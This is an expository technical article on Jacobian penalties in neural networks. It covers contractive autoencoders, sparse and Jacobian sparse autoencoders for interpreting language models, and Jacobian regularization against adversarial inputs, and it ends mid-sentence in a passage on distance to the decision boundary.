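# Jacobian penalties and sparse computation in neural networks

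## The Jacobian, and small versus sparse sensitivity

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, at a given input point. A Jacobian penalty is a term added to a neural network's training loss to limit how the network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs. Some penalties shrink all the derivatives, while others leave a few large and push the rest toward zero, so that each output depends on only a few inputs. Researchers were applying the first kind to small image models by 2011. By 2025 they were applying the second kind to parts of language models, in the hope of working out what those parts compute.

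### Layers, attention and the MLP

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The outputs are the layer's activations. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task.

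Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one activation vector for each token position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines the attention part of a transformer layer as computing, for each position, a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the positions in the text, with weights set by "query" and "key" vectors. Attention is therefore the part that carries information between positions.

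The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), also called the feedforward network. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the MLP consists of two linear maps with a ReLU between them. The first map expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second compresses it back to 512. The MLP acts on each position separately, so it has one Jacobian of modest size per token, which makes it the easier part to penalize.

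### A Jacobian by hand

Suppose a function f turns a vector x with n entries into a vector y with m entries. Its Jacobian J(x) has m rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is

Jᵢⱼ(x) = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ.

Row i of the Jacobian J(x) lists how output i responds to each input, and column j lists how input j affects each output. The Jacobian matters for stability because it determines how a small disturbance ε to the input changes the output, to first order. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) starts from the Taylor expansion f(x + ε) = f(x) + J(x)ε + terms of order ε². The weights stay fixed here, whereas ordinary training uses derivatives with respect to the weights.

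Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂

At the input (1, 2), the two sums inside the ReLUs are 3 and −1, so h₂ is zero and stays zero under any small change to the input. Near this point both outputs equal x₁ + x₂, so both rows of the Jacobian are (1, 1).

At the input (2, 1) the sums are 3 and 1 and both hidden units are on. The algebra then collapses: y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 2x₂, and the Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). In matrix form the chain rule gives J = W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. (Exactly on the line x₁ = x₂ the second ReLU sits at its kink and the derivative does not exist; software just picks a value.)

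So the Jacobian varies from point to point, and can be half zeros at one point and have no zeros at another. It also may not predict the effect of larger changes. At (2, 1) the entry linking x₂ to y₁ is zero, yet raising x₂ from 1 to 4 moves y₁ from 4 to 6, because h₂ switches off on the way. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025), a study of simulated robots, gives the general rule that if an output does not depend on an input at all, the matching entry must be zero, but a zero entry at one point does not prove that the output never depends on the input.

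### The penalized loss

Nearly every method in this area minimizes some version of

average over the data of [ task loss(x) + λ · ‖J(x)‖ ],

where ‖J(x)‖ is a norm, a single number for the size of the matrix, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. With λ at zero this is ordinary training. The task loss has to be there. A function that ignores its input has a Jacobian of zero everywhere, so the penalty alone would favour what Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, call a "useless constant representation". The average runs over data points, too, which means that the penalty acts directly only where there are data.

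The methods differ mainly in which function they differentiate and which norm they use. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and most penalties use its square. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The slope of a² is 2a, so a squared penalty pushes less on an entry as it shrinks, and many small entries can remain. The slope of |a| has the same size all the way down to zero, so an L1 penalty tends to drive small entries to zero while some large ones remain.

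Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida note that the L1 norm of an m × n matrix is at least the Frobenius norm and at most √(mn) times the Frobenius norm. Shrinking the Frobenius norm therefore lowers the upper bound on the L1 norm, but it does not determine how the remaining sensitivity is spread over the entries.

### The same map in turned coordinates

Let A be the Jacobian at the point (1, 2), with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and let B be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). Both have Frobenius norm 2, because the squares of their entries sum to 4. A has L1 norm 4 and B has L1 norm 2, the largest and smallest values the inequality allows for a two-by-two matrix with Frobenius norm 2.

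Yet A and B describe the same linear map in different coordinates. A sends (1, 1) to (2, 2) and (−1, 1) to (0, 0), so it doubles vectors along the first diagonal and sends vectors along the second to zero. If we rotate the input and output axes by 45 degrees to lie along these diagonals, the map doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, so its matrix is B. That is, B = RᵀAR, where the columns of R are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2.

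Rotations don't change the Frobenius norm, because its square is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of JᵀJ, and the rotation matrices cancel inside the trace. A Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian therefore doesn't push training toward B's coordinates over A's, whereas an L1 penalty is half as large for B.

The rotated axes simplify the toy network at every input, not just at one point. Let u and v be the inputs along the new axes. In the new coordinates, the first output is 2·ReLU(u) and the second is −2·ReLU(−v). The network seemed to make every output depend on every input, but it is two separate functions of one variable each. People who look for sparse Jacobians in language models hope to find this kind of structure.

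It also shows that sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Any single matrix can be made diagonal by rotating its inputs and outputs separately, using a standard factorization called the singular value decomposition. It is harder to find one fixed set of coordinates that gives sparsity across all the data and that people can interpret.

### Autoencoders, latents and TopK

The raw coordinates of a language model's activation vectors often fail the second part of that requirement. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single neuron may respond in several unrelated contexts. Researchers therefore look for better coordinates, usually with a kind of autoencoder.

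An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. The encoder computes the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from it. Each coordinate of the code is a latent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for the activation vectors of another model, with only a few nonzero latents for any one input but many more latents in total than the vector has dimensions. It therefore does much more than rotate the axes of activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own direction in that space and adds the results. These directions serve as a dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept.

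Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the encoder and decoder as

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b,

and train them to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (0.2, 3.1, −1.0, 1.4, 0.6) become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0). The device comes from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Earlier SAEs for language models used a ReLU and an L1 penalty on the latents themselves, which also shrinks the latents that ought to stay large; TopK makes that penalty unnecessary. Gao and colleagues used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4. TopK has rivals: He and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, so that the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

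### Sparse activations, sparse weights, sparse Jacobians and low rank

The old L1 penalty on SAE latents is easy to confuse with an L1 penalty on a Jacobian, and the word "sparse" adds to the confusion. Rhodes and Lee (2021) explain in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* that other researchers already used "sparse" for models with mostly zero codes and for models with mostly zero weights, and that their own use of the word matches neither.

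Sparse activations are vectors with few nonzero entries, such as the TopK output (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0). The sparsity of a computation's inputs doesn't determine what the computation does with them, so each of the two active latents in this example could still affect every output.

Sparse weights are weight matrices with few nonzero entries. In the sparsest transformers trained in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Sparse weights need not give a sparse Jacobian, because a product of sparse matrices can be full. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs could have one hidden unit connected to every input and every output with weights of 1, and no other connections. Only 200 of its 20,000 weights are nonzero, but while that unit is on, all 10,000 entries of the Jacobian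 equal 1. A Jacobian can also be sparser than the weights. All eight weights of the toy network are nonzero, but half of its Jacobian at (2, 1) is zero. Rhodes and Lee make both points.

A sparse Jacobian has few nonzero entries. An example is the 100-by-100 identity matrix, where each output depends on exactly one input. This matrix has a full rank of 100, meaning the output can move in 100 independent directions. By contrast, the network with a single active hidden unit has a Jacobian with no zeros and a rank of 1, because its outputs depend only on the sum of the inputs.

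Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, encourage the Jacobian to have low rank by penalizing its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The nuclear norm is the L1 norm of these factors and, like the Frobenius norm, does not change under rotation. A function with a low-rank Jacobian varies along only a few directions, but each of those directions may mix every input.

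| Rows of the Jacobian | Frobenius norm | L1 norm | Nuclear norm | Nonzero entries | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 0), (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2.83 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first and last rows of the table have the same L1 norm but different numbers of zeros. The L1 norm is used as a substitute for the number of nonzero entries, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly, but it also depends on the size of those entries. Halving every entry of a matrix halves its L1 norm without creating any zeros.

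### What the penalties are for

The oldest of the three main purposes is stable features. Rifai and colleagues hypothesized that a good representation of a likely input should barely change when the input does, so they penalized the squared Frobenius norm of an autoencoder's encoder Jacobian, which makes it a contractive autoencoder. The second purpose is robustness. Hoffman and colleagues penalized the Jacobian of a classifier's output scores with respect to the input image, so that random noise or a small deliberate alteration would be less likely to change the predicted class. Both purposes require the Jacobian to be small, and the choice of coordinates hardly matters.

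A network's computation has to be sparse for people to understand it. Rhodes and Lee put an L1 penalty on the Jacobian of an image generator so that each latent would control a separate factor of the image. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They used one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with an L1 penalty on the Jacobian between the two sets of latents. They compare a Python function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000, which nobody could reason about even if every argument had a clear name. If we treat the computation as a graph, an edge is a dependence of one downstream latent on one upstream latent, and the computation is sparse when each latent has few incoming edges.

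## Contractive autoencoders

In 2011, researchers often trained image classifiers in two stages. They first trained one or more autoencoders on unlabelled images, then used the encoders' weights as the starting point for a classifier, which they trained on labelled images. Many of these autoencoders had more hidden units than inputs. Such a network can copy its input without learning useful features, so the first stage needed a constraint. In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) used a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian as that constraint.

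### The loss and its closed form

With f for the encoder, g for the decoder and h = f(x) for the code of an input x, training minimizes

sum over training examples x of [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J_f(x)‖² ],

where L is the reconstruction error, J_f(x) is the Jacobian of the encoder and the norm is the Frobenius norm. L can be the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction, or the cross-entropy, an error measure for values between 0 and 1.

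Each hidden unit computes hⱼ = s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ is the unit's weight vector, bⱼ is an offset and s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The slope of the sigmoid at z is s(z)(1 − s(z)), so the chain rule gives

∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)wⱼᵢ.

Squaring these entries and adding them up gives the whole penalty:

‖J_f(x)‖² = Σⱼ (hⱼ(1 − hⱼ))² ‖wⱼ‖².

This needs only the activations and the lengths of the weight vectors, so it costs about as much as computing the reconstruction error.

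For example, a unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) has ‖w‖² = 25. The table gives its share of the penalty in three situations.

| Weights | w·x + b | h | h(1 − h) | Share of the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| (3, 4) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

Halving the weights divides the penalty by four. A unit is saturated when it is on a flat part of the sigmoid, with an activation close to 0 or 1. Saturating the unit divides the penalty by about 200, even if the weights stay the same.

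Larger weights can lower the penalty. With no offset and the input (0.24, 0.32), the weights (3, 4) give a sum of 2 and a penalty of 0.28. Doubling the weights raises the sum to 4 and lowers the penalty to 0.03. The unit becomes steeper where its sum is zero, but this adds nothing to the loss if no training example lies there. A saturated unit can still distinguish two groups of images if it is near 0 for one and near 1 for the other, even though it hardly responds to small changes within either group.

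### Reconstruction and tied weights

The reconstruction error keeps the code from collapsing to a constant, because the decoder cannot rebuild two different images from the same code. In a survey of autoencoders, Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) describe the reconstruction error and the penalty as opposing terms, because the penalty makes codes more alike, which makes reconstruction harder.

However, an autoencoder can reduce this penalty just by scaling its encoder weights down and its decoder weights up. Suppose a linear autoencoder has one input x, the code h = wx and the reconstruction vh. Reconstruction is perfect whenever vw = 1. With w = 0.01 and v = 100, the penalty w² is only 0.0001, but the code holds the same information in different units. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint, so a sigmoid autoencoder can be rescaled in almost the same way. Rifai and colleagues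 prevented this with tied weights, which means that the decoder's weight matrix is the transpose of the encoder's. In the linear example, v must then equal w, so shrinking the encoder also shrinks the decoder.

The tied linear case also shows how a penalty that treats all directions alike can end up suppressing only some of them. Let the input have mean zero and variance q, and write u for w². The average loss is

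q(1 − u)² + λu,

which is smallest at u = 1 − λ/(2q), or at u = 0 if q is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a variance of 10 gives u = 0.95, a variance of 1 gives u = 0.5, and a variance of 0.4 gives u = 0. With many inputs and enough hidden units, the same formula holds separately for each principal axis of the data (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently). The encoder therefore keeps the directions in which the data vary a lot, and drops the ones in which they hardly vary.

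### Weight decay and sparse codes

For a linear encoder, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, which is ordinary weight decay. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) restates this equivalence for tied weights. The contractive penalty differs from weight decay only when the encoder is nonlinear, because its units can then saturate.

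Saturation also connects the penalty to sparse codes. A sigmoid unit with an activation of 0.02 has a slope of about 0.02, so its row of the Jacobian is close to zero. An autoencoder that keeps most activations near zero is therefore likely to be contractive, even without the penalty. But a contractive code can also have most activations near one, because a unit at 0.98 has the same small slope.

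### Noise as a Jacobian penalty

The main alternative was the denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted one. When the corruption is a small amount of Gaussian noise, this training amounts to adding a Jacobian penalty slightly different from the one above.

Write r(x) = g(f(x)) for the whole reconstruction, and let the noise ε have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance σ². A Taylor expansion gives r(x + ε) = r(x) + J_r(x)ε plus terms of second order in ε. When we put this into the squared error and average over the noise, the terms linear in ε vanish because the noise has mean zero. The average of ‖J_r(x)ε‖² is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J_r(x). To second order, then,

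average of ‖r(x + ε) − x‖² ≈ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖² + σ²(r(x) − x)·Δr(x),

where Δr(x) lists, for each output, the sum of its second derivatives with respect to the inputs. The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error and the second is a Jacobian penalty with λ = σ². The third is a leftover that shrinks as the reconstruction improves. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove that the leftover becomes negligible if r(x) approaches x as the noise goes to zero. For a linear autoencoder the second derivatives are zero, and the formula without the leftover is exact for noise of any size.

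The Jacobian here, J_r, is that of the whole reconstruction function, whereas the contractive autoencoder penalizes only the encoder's Jacobian. In their technical report, Rifai and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing only the encoder. First, the classifier uses only the encoder's features, so making the decoder less sensitive doesn't help it. Second, J_r is the product of the decoder's and encoder's Jacobians, so training could lower a penalty on J_r by shrinking the decoder's Jacobian, which could make the reconstruction error harder to minimize.

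If the penalty applies to the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, the network can't lower it by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder to compensate, even when their weights aren't tied. Scaling the encoder down by a factor of 100 and the decoder up by the same factor leaves their product, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. Alain and Bengio got better results with untied weights when they trained a denoising autoencoder on points along a spiral.

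Noise can also produce the encoder penalty if it is added instead to the sum wⱼ·x + bⱼ inside each hidden unit, as in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014). A small disturbance εⱼ changes the activation by hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)εⱼ, and a linear decoder with tied weights multiplies that change by the vector wⱼ. The expected squared error rises by σ²(hⱼ(1 − hⱼ))²‖wⱼ‖² per unit, which is the closed form given earlier.

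Alain and Bengio also worked out what an autoencoder learns under a small penalty on the whole reconstruction. With unlimited capacity and data, the best reconstruction satisfies

r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇log p(x),

where p is the probability density of the data. The gradient on the right, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so the autoencoder nudges each input towards more likely ones. We can check this for a single Gaussian input with mean zero and variance q. The best linear reconstruction is r(x) = qx/(q + σ²), so r(x) − x is about −σ²x/q for small σ, and the score of this Gaussian is −x/q.

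This result applies to small noise and regions with data. In the spiral experiment, with a noise level of 0.01, the learned arrows behaved well near the spiral but were "out of control" farther away, because too few corrupted examples landed there.

### The experiments

Rifai and colleagues first compared encoders with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects). They pretrained each encoder without labels, measured its Jacobian, and trained the whole network as a classifier. The baselines included a plain autoencoder, one with weight decay, denoising autoencoders with either Gaussian noise or masking noise (which sets random pixels to zero), and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model that yields an encoder of the same form. They counted a unit as saturated if its activation was below 0.05 or above 0.95.

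| Pretraining | MNIST error | MNIST Jacobian norm (× 10⁻⁴) | MNIST saturated units | CIFAR error | CIFAR Jacobian norm (× 10⁻⁵) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractive | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% | 47.86% | 2.40 |
| Denoising, Gaussian | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% | 54.81% | 4.94 |
| Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 2.50 | 79% | – | – |
| Denoising, masking | 1.57% | 7.87 | 68% | 49.03% | 4.85 |
| Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 13% | 55.03% | 34.9 |
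| Plain | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% | 55.47% | 44.9 |

The contractive autoencoder has the lowest error on both sets, but on MNIST its lead over Gaussian denoising is 4 images out of 10,000. These two methods reached similar Jacobian norms with very different shares of saturated units, so a small Jacobian does not require heavy saturation.

Rifai and colleagues write that the Jacobian norm "strongly correlates" with the final error. The correlation rests on a handful of models and has clear exceptions. On MNIST, weight decay gave a smaller norm but a higher error than masking noise. On CIFAR, the two denoising autoencoders had nearly equal norms, but their errors differed by almost six percentage points. A small Jacobian may well help, but these results don't isolate its effect from the other differences between the methods.

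The second set of experiments used stacks, in which each autoencoder trains on the code of the one below. The tasks were five variants of MNIST and two that involved telling tall rectangles from wide ones. Each digit variant had 10,000 training images and 50,000 test images. Rifai and colleagues compared stacks of two contractive autoencoders with published results for three-layer stacks built with other methods.

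| Test set | Contractive, 2 layers | Denoising, 3 layers | Boltzmann machines, 3 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits ("basic") | 2.48% | 2.84% | 3.11% |
| Rotated digits | 9.66% | 9.53% | 10.30% |
| Digits on random noise | 10.90% | 10.30% | 6.73% |
| Digits on image backgrounds | 15.50% | 16.68% | 16.31% |
| Rotated digits on image backgrounds | 45.23% | 43.76% | 47.39% |
| Rectangles | 1.21% | 1.99% | 2.60% |
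| Rectangles with images | 21.54% | 21.59% | 22.50% |

Judging by the 95% confidence intervals, the contractive stack beats the denoising stack on three datasets (basic digits, image backgrounds and plain rectangles), loses on two and ties on two. This is a good result for a network with one layer fewer. The Boltzmann machines do far better than both stacks on random-noise backgrounds.

A later comparison by Poole and colleagues suggests that the advantage depends on the second stage of training. They pretrained networks with 2,000 hidden units on MNIST. With standard training afterwards, the contractive network made 149 test errors, compared with 145 for the denoising network and 164 for the plain one. When they used dropout, which switches off random units, during the second stage, the counts fell to 109, 128 and 143 respectively. Their own combination of input noise and dropout in both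 stages made 99 errors.

### Contraction curves and singular values

The Jacobian may be small at the data because the encoder shrinks distances everywhere. To check for this, Rifai and colleagues took an image from the validation set and a random point at distance r from it, and computed the contraction ratio, which is the distance between their codes divided by r. A low ratio means strong contraction. Plotting the average ratio against r gives a contraction curve.

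For most of the models, the ratio fell steadily with distance as more units saturated. For the contractive autoencoder, it rose at first, peaked at about the largest distance between two training examples, and then fell. Its contraction was therefore strongest close to the data, a pattern that uniform shrinking could not produce. With two layers, the curve was flatter at short and medium distances and peaked farther out.

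The singular values of the encoder's Jacobian measure how much it contracts the input in each direction. On the grey-scale CIFAR images, the contractive autoencoder had fewer large singular values than the other models, and they fell off more sharply, so its code responded mainly to changes in a few directions. The denoising autoencoder came second.

Rifai and colleagues explain this with the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. Shifting or rotating a digit moves it along the surface and gives another plausible digit, whereas changing pixels at random moves it off. The encoder has to respond to movement along the surface, or the decoder could not tell neighbouring images apart. Movement off the surface matters little for reconstruction, so the penalty can suppress the encoder's response to it. This is the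 same as the earlier linear calculation, except that a nonlinear encoder can stay sensitive to different directions at different points.

### Few directions, many edges

This structure is approximately low rank, in the sense of the previous section. The Jacobian still has many tiny singular values, so the number of directions depends on the choice of cutoff. In the tied linear case the rank itself drops, because the penalty ‖W‖² equals the nuclear norm of WᵀW, the matrix that maps inputs to reconstructions.

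A low-rank Jacobian can still have many edges, meaning nonzero entries, each of which shows that one hidden unit depends on one pixel. For example, shifting a digit sideways changes pixels all along its outline. If the shift changes 150 pixels and 100 hidden units respond to it, that one direction can produce 15,000 edges.

The closed form also shows why the penalty does little to make these entries sparse. The row of the Jacobian for unit j is hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)wⱼ, a scaled copy of the unit's weight vector, so saturation shrinks every entry in the row by the same factor. In the MNIST network, 86% of the 1,000 units were saturated on an average image, which left about 140 rows with appreciable values. This reduces the number of units to explain, but each remaining unit can still depend on all 784 pixels, which allows more than 100,000 edges for a single image. The later L1 penalty on the Jacobian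 between the latents of language models targets individual entries instead.

### The higher-order variant and the learned directions

The contractive penalty controls the slope of the encoder at the training points but not how quickly the slope changes nearby. A follow-up method, the higher-order contractive autoencoder, adds the term

γ · average over ε of ‖J(x) − J(x + ε)‖²,

where ε is Gaussian noise and γ sets the strength. For small noise, the difference between the two Jacobians is approximately the matrix of second derivatives applied to ε, so the term penalizes curvature. Computing all the second derivatives would be prohibitively expensive, whereas a random sample of ε requires only a second Jacobian. The aim is to keep the encoder insensitive over a wider region around each example.

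In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues used this variant to test whether the sensitive directions correspond to meaningful changes in the input. They took the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian at each training example and, for image data, displayed them as pictures. For digits, most looked like small shifts and rotations. For CIFAR-10, they seemed to change parts of objects, and for news articles, they corresponded to adding or removing related words.

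They then trained a digit classifier with an extra penalty on its response to movement along 15 of these directions, assuming that a slightly shifted 4 is still a 4. The MNIST error fell from 1.04% to 0.81%, and with only 100 labelled digits it fell from 13.47% to 12.03%. These results support the manifold interpretation better than the spectra do, because the penalty would probably not have reduced the error if the directions had been arbitrary.

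*A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) uses the same directions to generate images. The procedure adds JJᵀε to the code, where ε is random noise. Multiplying by JJᵀ concentrates the noise along the directions with large singular values. The decoder then turns the result into an image, and the process repeats. In the paper's experiments, this procedure appeared to move between different kinds of image more readily than Boltzmann machines did.

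### Contractive penalties in 2025 and 2026

Layer-by-layer pretraining has largely disappeared from image classification, but the contractive autoencoder is still used occasionally. *COLA* (2025) applies it to continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without losing old ones. The autoencoder's inputs are adapters, small sets of weights that fit a model to a particular task. The loss combines the 2011 penalty, with λ = 0.0001, and a reconstruction term based on the angle between the original and rebuilt weights. *COLA* reports that contractive autoencoders were chosen because they were consistently more stable than alternatives such as variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution.

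A diffusion policy produces an agent's actions by refining random noise in many steps, guided by a network that estimates the score. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) penalizes the local sensitivity of that network so that small errors do not grow from one step to the next. The method needs contraction along the entire path from noise to action, including stretches far from any training example, whereas a contractive autoencoder needs it only around the data.

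## Jacobian penalties for robustness to adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In photographs the change can be too faint to see. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a public classifier that correctly labels 84.84% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. When an attack could shift each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range, accuracy fell to zero.

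The usual defence is adversarial training, which alters each batch of training images to make the network misclassify them, then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. A Jacobian penalty takes less computation because it uses only the original images and doesn't require a search for harmful changes.

### Double backpropagation and two kinds of penalty

Jacobian penalties predate the problem of adversarial inputs. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) added a term to the loss L that limits the effect of small input changes, in order to improve their networks' performance on new data. The term is ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient g = ∇ₓL of the loss with respect to the input. They called the method double backpropagation because it runs backpropagation (the chain-rule procedure that computes a network's derivatives)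 twice. The first pass computes g, and the second computes the gradient of ‖g‖² with respect to the weights, so that training can reduce it.

This penalty differs from one on the Jacobian of the class scores. A classifier with K classes computes K scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities p. With the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability, the chain rule gives

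g = Jᵀ(p − y),

where J is the Jacobian of the scores and y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient is therefore a single weighted sum of the K rows of J, and the weights shrink to zero as the network becomes confident of the right answer.

For example, a network with one input x and two class scores, 10x and −10x, gives the second class a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 1. The loss gradient there is about −4 × 10⁻⁸, but the Jacobian of the class scores has a Frobenius norm of about 14. A loss-gradient penalty would therefore have almost no effect on this network, while a penalty on the class-score Jacobian would have a strong effect.

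Summing gradients can also hide sensitivity, because even large gradients can cancel. *ROAD* (2026), a method for training image generators, uses a second network that gives each image many scores. A penalty on the gradient of the average score is zero when the individual gradients cancel, so *ROAD* penalizes the full Jacobian instead.

A penalty on the full Jacobian penalizes a network even when a change in the input shifts all its scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The cross-Lipschitz penalty avoids this by using the differences between pairs of rows of the Jacobian. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 such pairs.

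### The first-order argument

A small perturbation δ to the input changes the loss by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε, the best first-order attack moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Coordinate i contributes about ε|gᵢ| to the increase in loss, so the total increase is about ε times the L1 norm of g.

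If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of δ, the best direction is that of g, and the loss rises by ε times the L2 norm, ‖g‖₂. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best perturbation changes only the coordinate to which the loss is most sensitive. In each case, the norm that measures the gradient is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The table compares two gradients with the same L2 norm.

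| Limit on the perturbation | Worst first-order rise in loss | g = (1, 0, 0, 0) | g = (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε in every coordinate | ε times the L1 norm | ε | 2ε |
| Euclidean length ε | ε times the L2 norm | ε | ε |
| Absolute changes sum to ε | ε times the largest entry | ε | ε/2 |

The gradient's L1 norm can be very large for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the gradient is equally large in each, its L1 norm is 388 times its L2 norm. Tiny changes to every value then add up to a large change in the loss. *First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) proves that in many standard networks, before training, the L1 norm of the gradient grows as the square root of the number of inputs. In the paper's experiments, this dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary and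 robust training, though stronger regularization weakened it.

The same argument links the penalty to adversarial training, which tries to minimize the loss on the worst allowed image. The linear estimate of that loss is L + ε‖g‖₁. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, obtain the squared penalty by removing the fixed limit on the perturbation size s and instead subtracting s²/(2c) from the attacker's gain. The gain is then s‖g‖ − s²/(2c), which has a maximum of c‖g‖²/2 at s = c‖g‖. If the loss curves, but not too sharply, a larger weight on the penalty still gives an upper bound on the gain.

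The norm of the penalty should therefore match the expected attack. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) follows this rule by using the Frobenius norm for Euclidean attacks and the L1 norm for attacks that limit the change to each coordinate. Overall, the penalties narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data.

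### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier changes its answer where the right class's score falls to the level of a rival's. Let the margin m(x) be the difference between these two scores. If the scores were linear, the boundary would be flat and its distance from x would be m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₂. The gradient ∇m is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, and its length is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm of J. From this Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, derive the estimate

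distance to the boundary ≥ (smallest margin) / (√2 ‖J(x)‖),

which holds to first order. With scores 3x₁ and 4x₂ at the point (3, 1), the margin is 9 − 4 = 5 and its gradient is (3, −4), with length 5. The true distance is 1. The Jacobian also has norm 5, so the estimate guarantees 0.71.

Robustness depends as much on the margin as on the Jacobian. Dividing all the scores by ten divides both the Jacobian and the margin by ten but doesn't move the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss discourages this rescaling because it is lower when margins are larger.

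The estimate fails when the slope changes between the data point and the boundary. Consider a one-dimensional network with

m(x) = 1 − 0.1x − 9.9·ReLU(x − 0.1).

At x = 0 the margin is 1 and the slope is −0.1, so a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 10 units. But the slope steepens to −10 at x = 0.1, and the margin reaches zero at x = 0.199. The estimate is about 50 times too large because the derivative at zero contains no information about the kink.

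Finlay and Oberman add a correction for this. Let ω(ε) be the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations up to size ε. No perturbation smaller than ε can change the answer if

(m(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇m(x)‖ ≥ ε,

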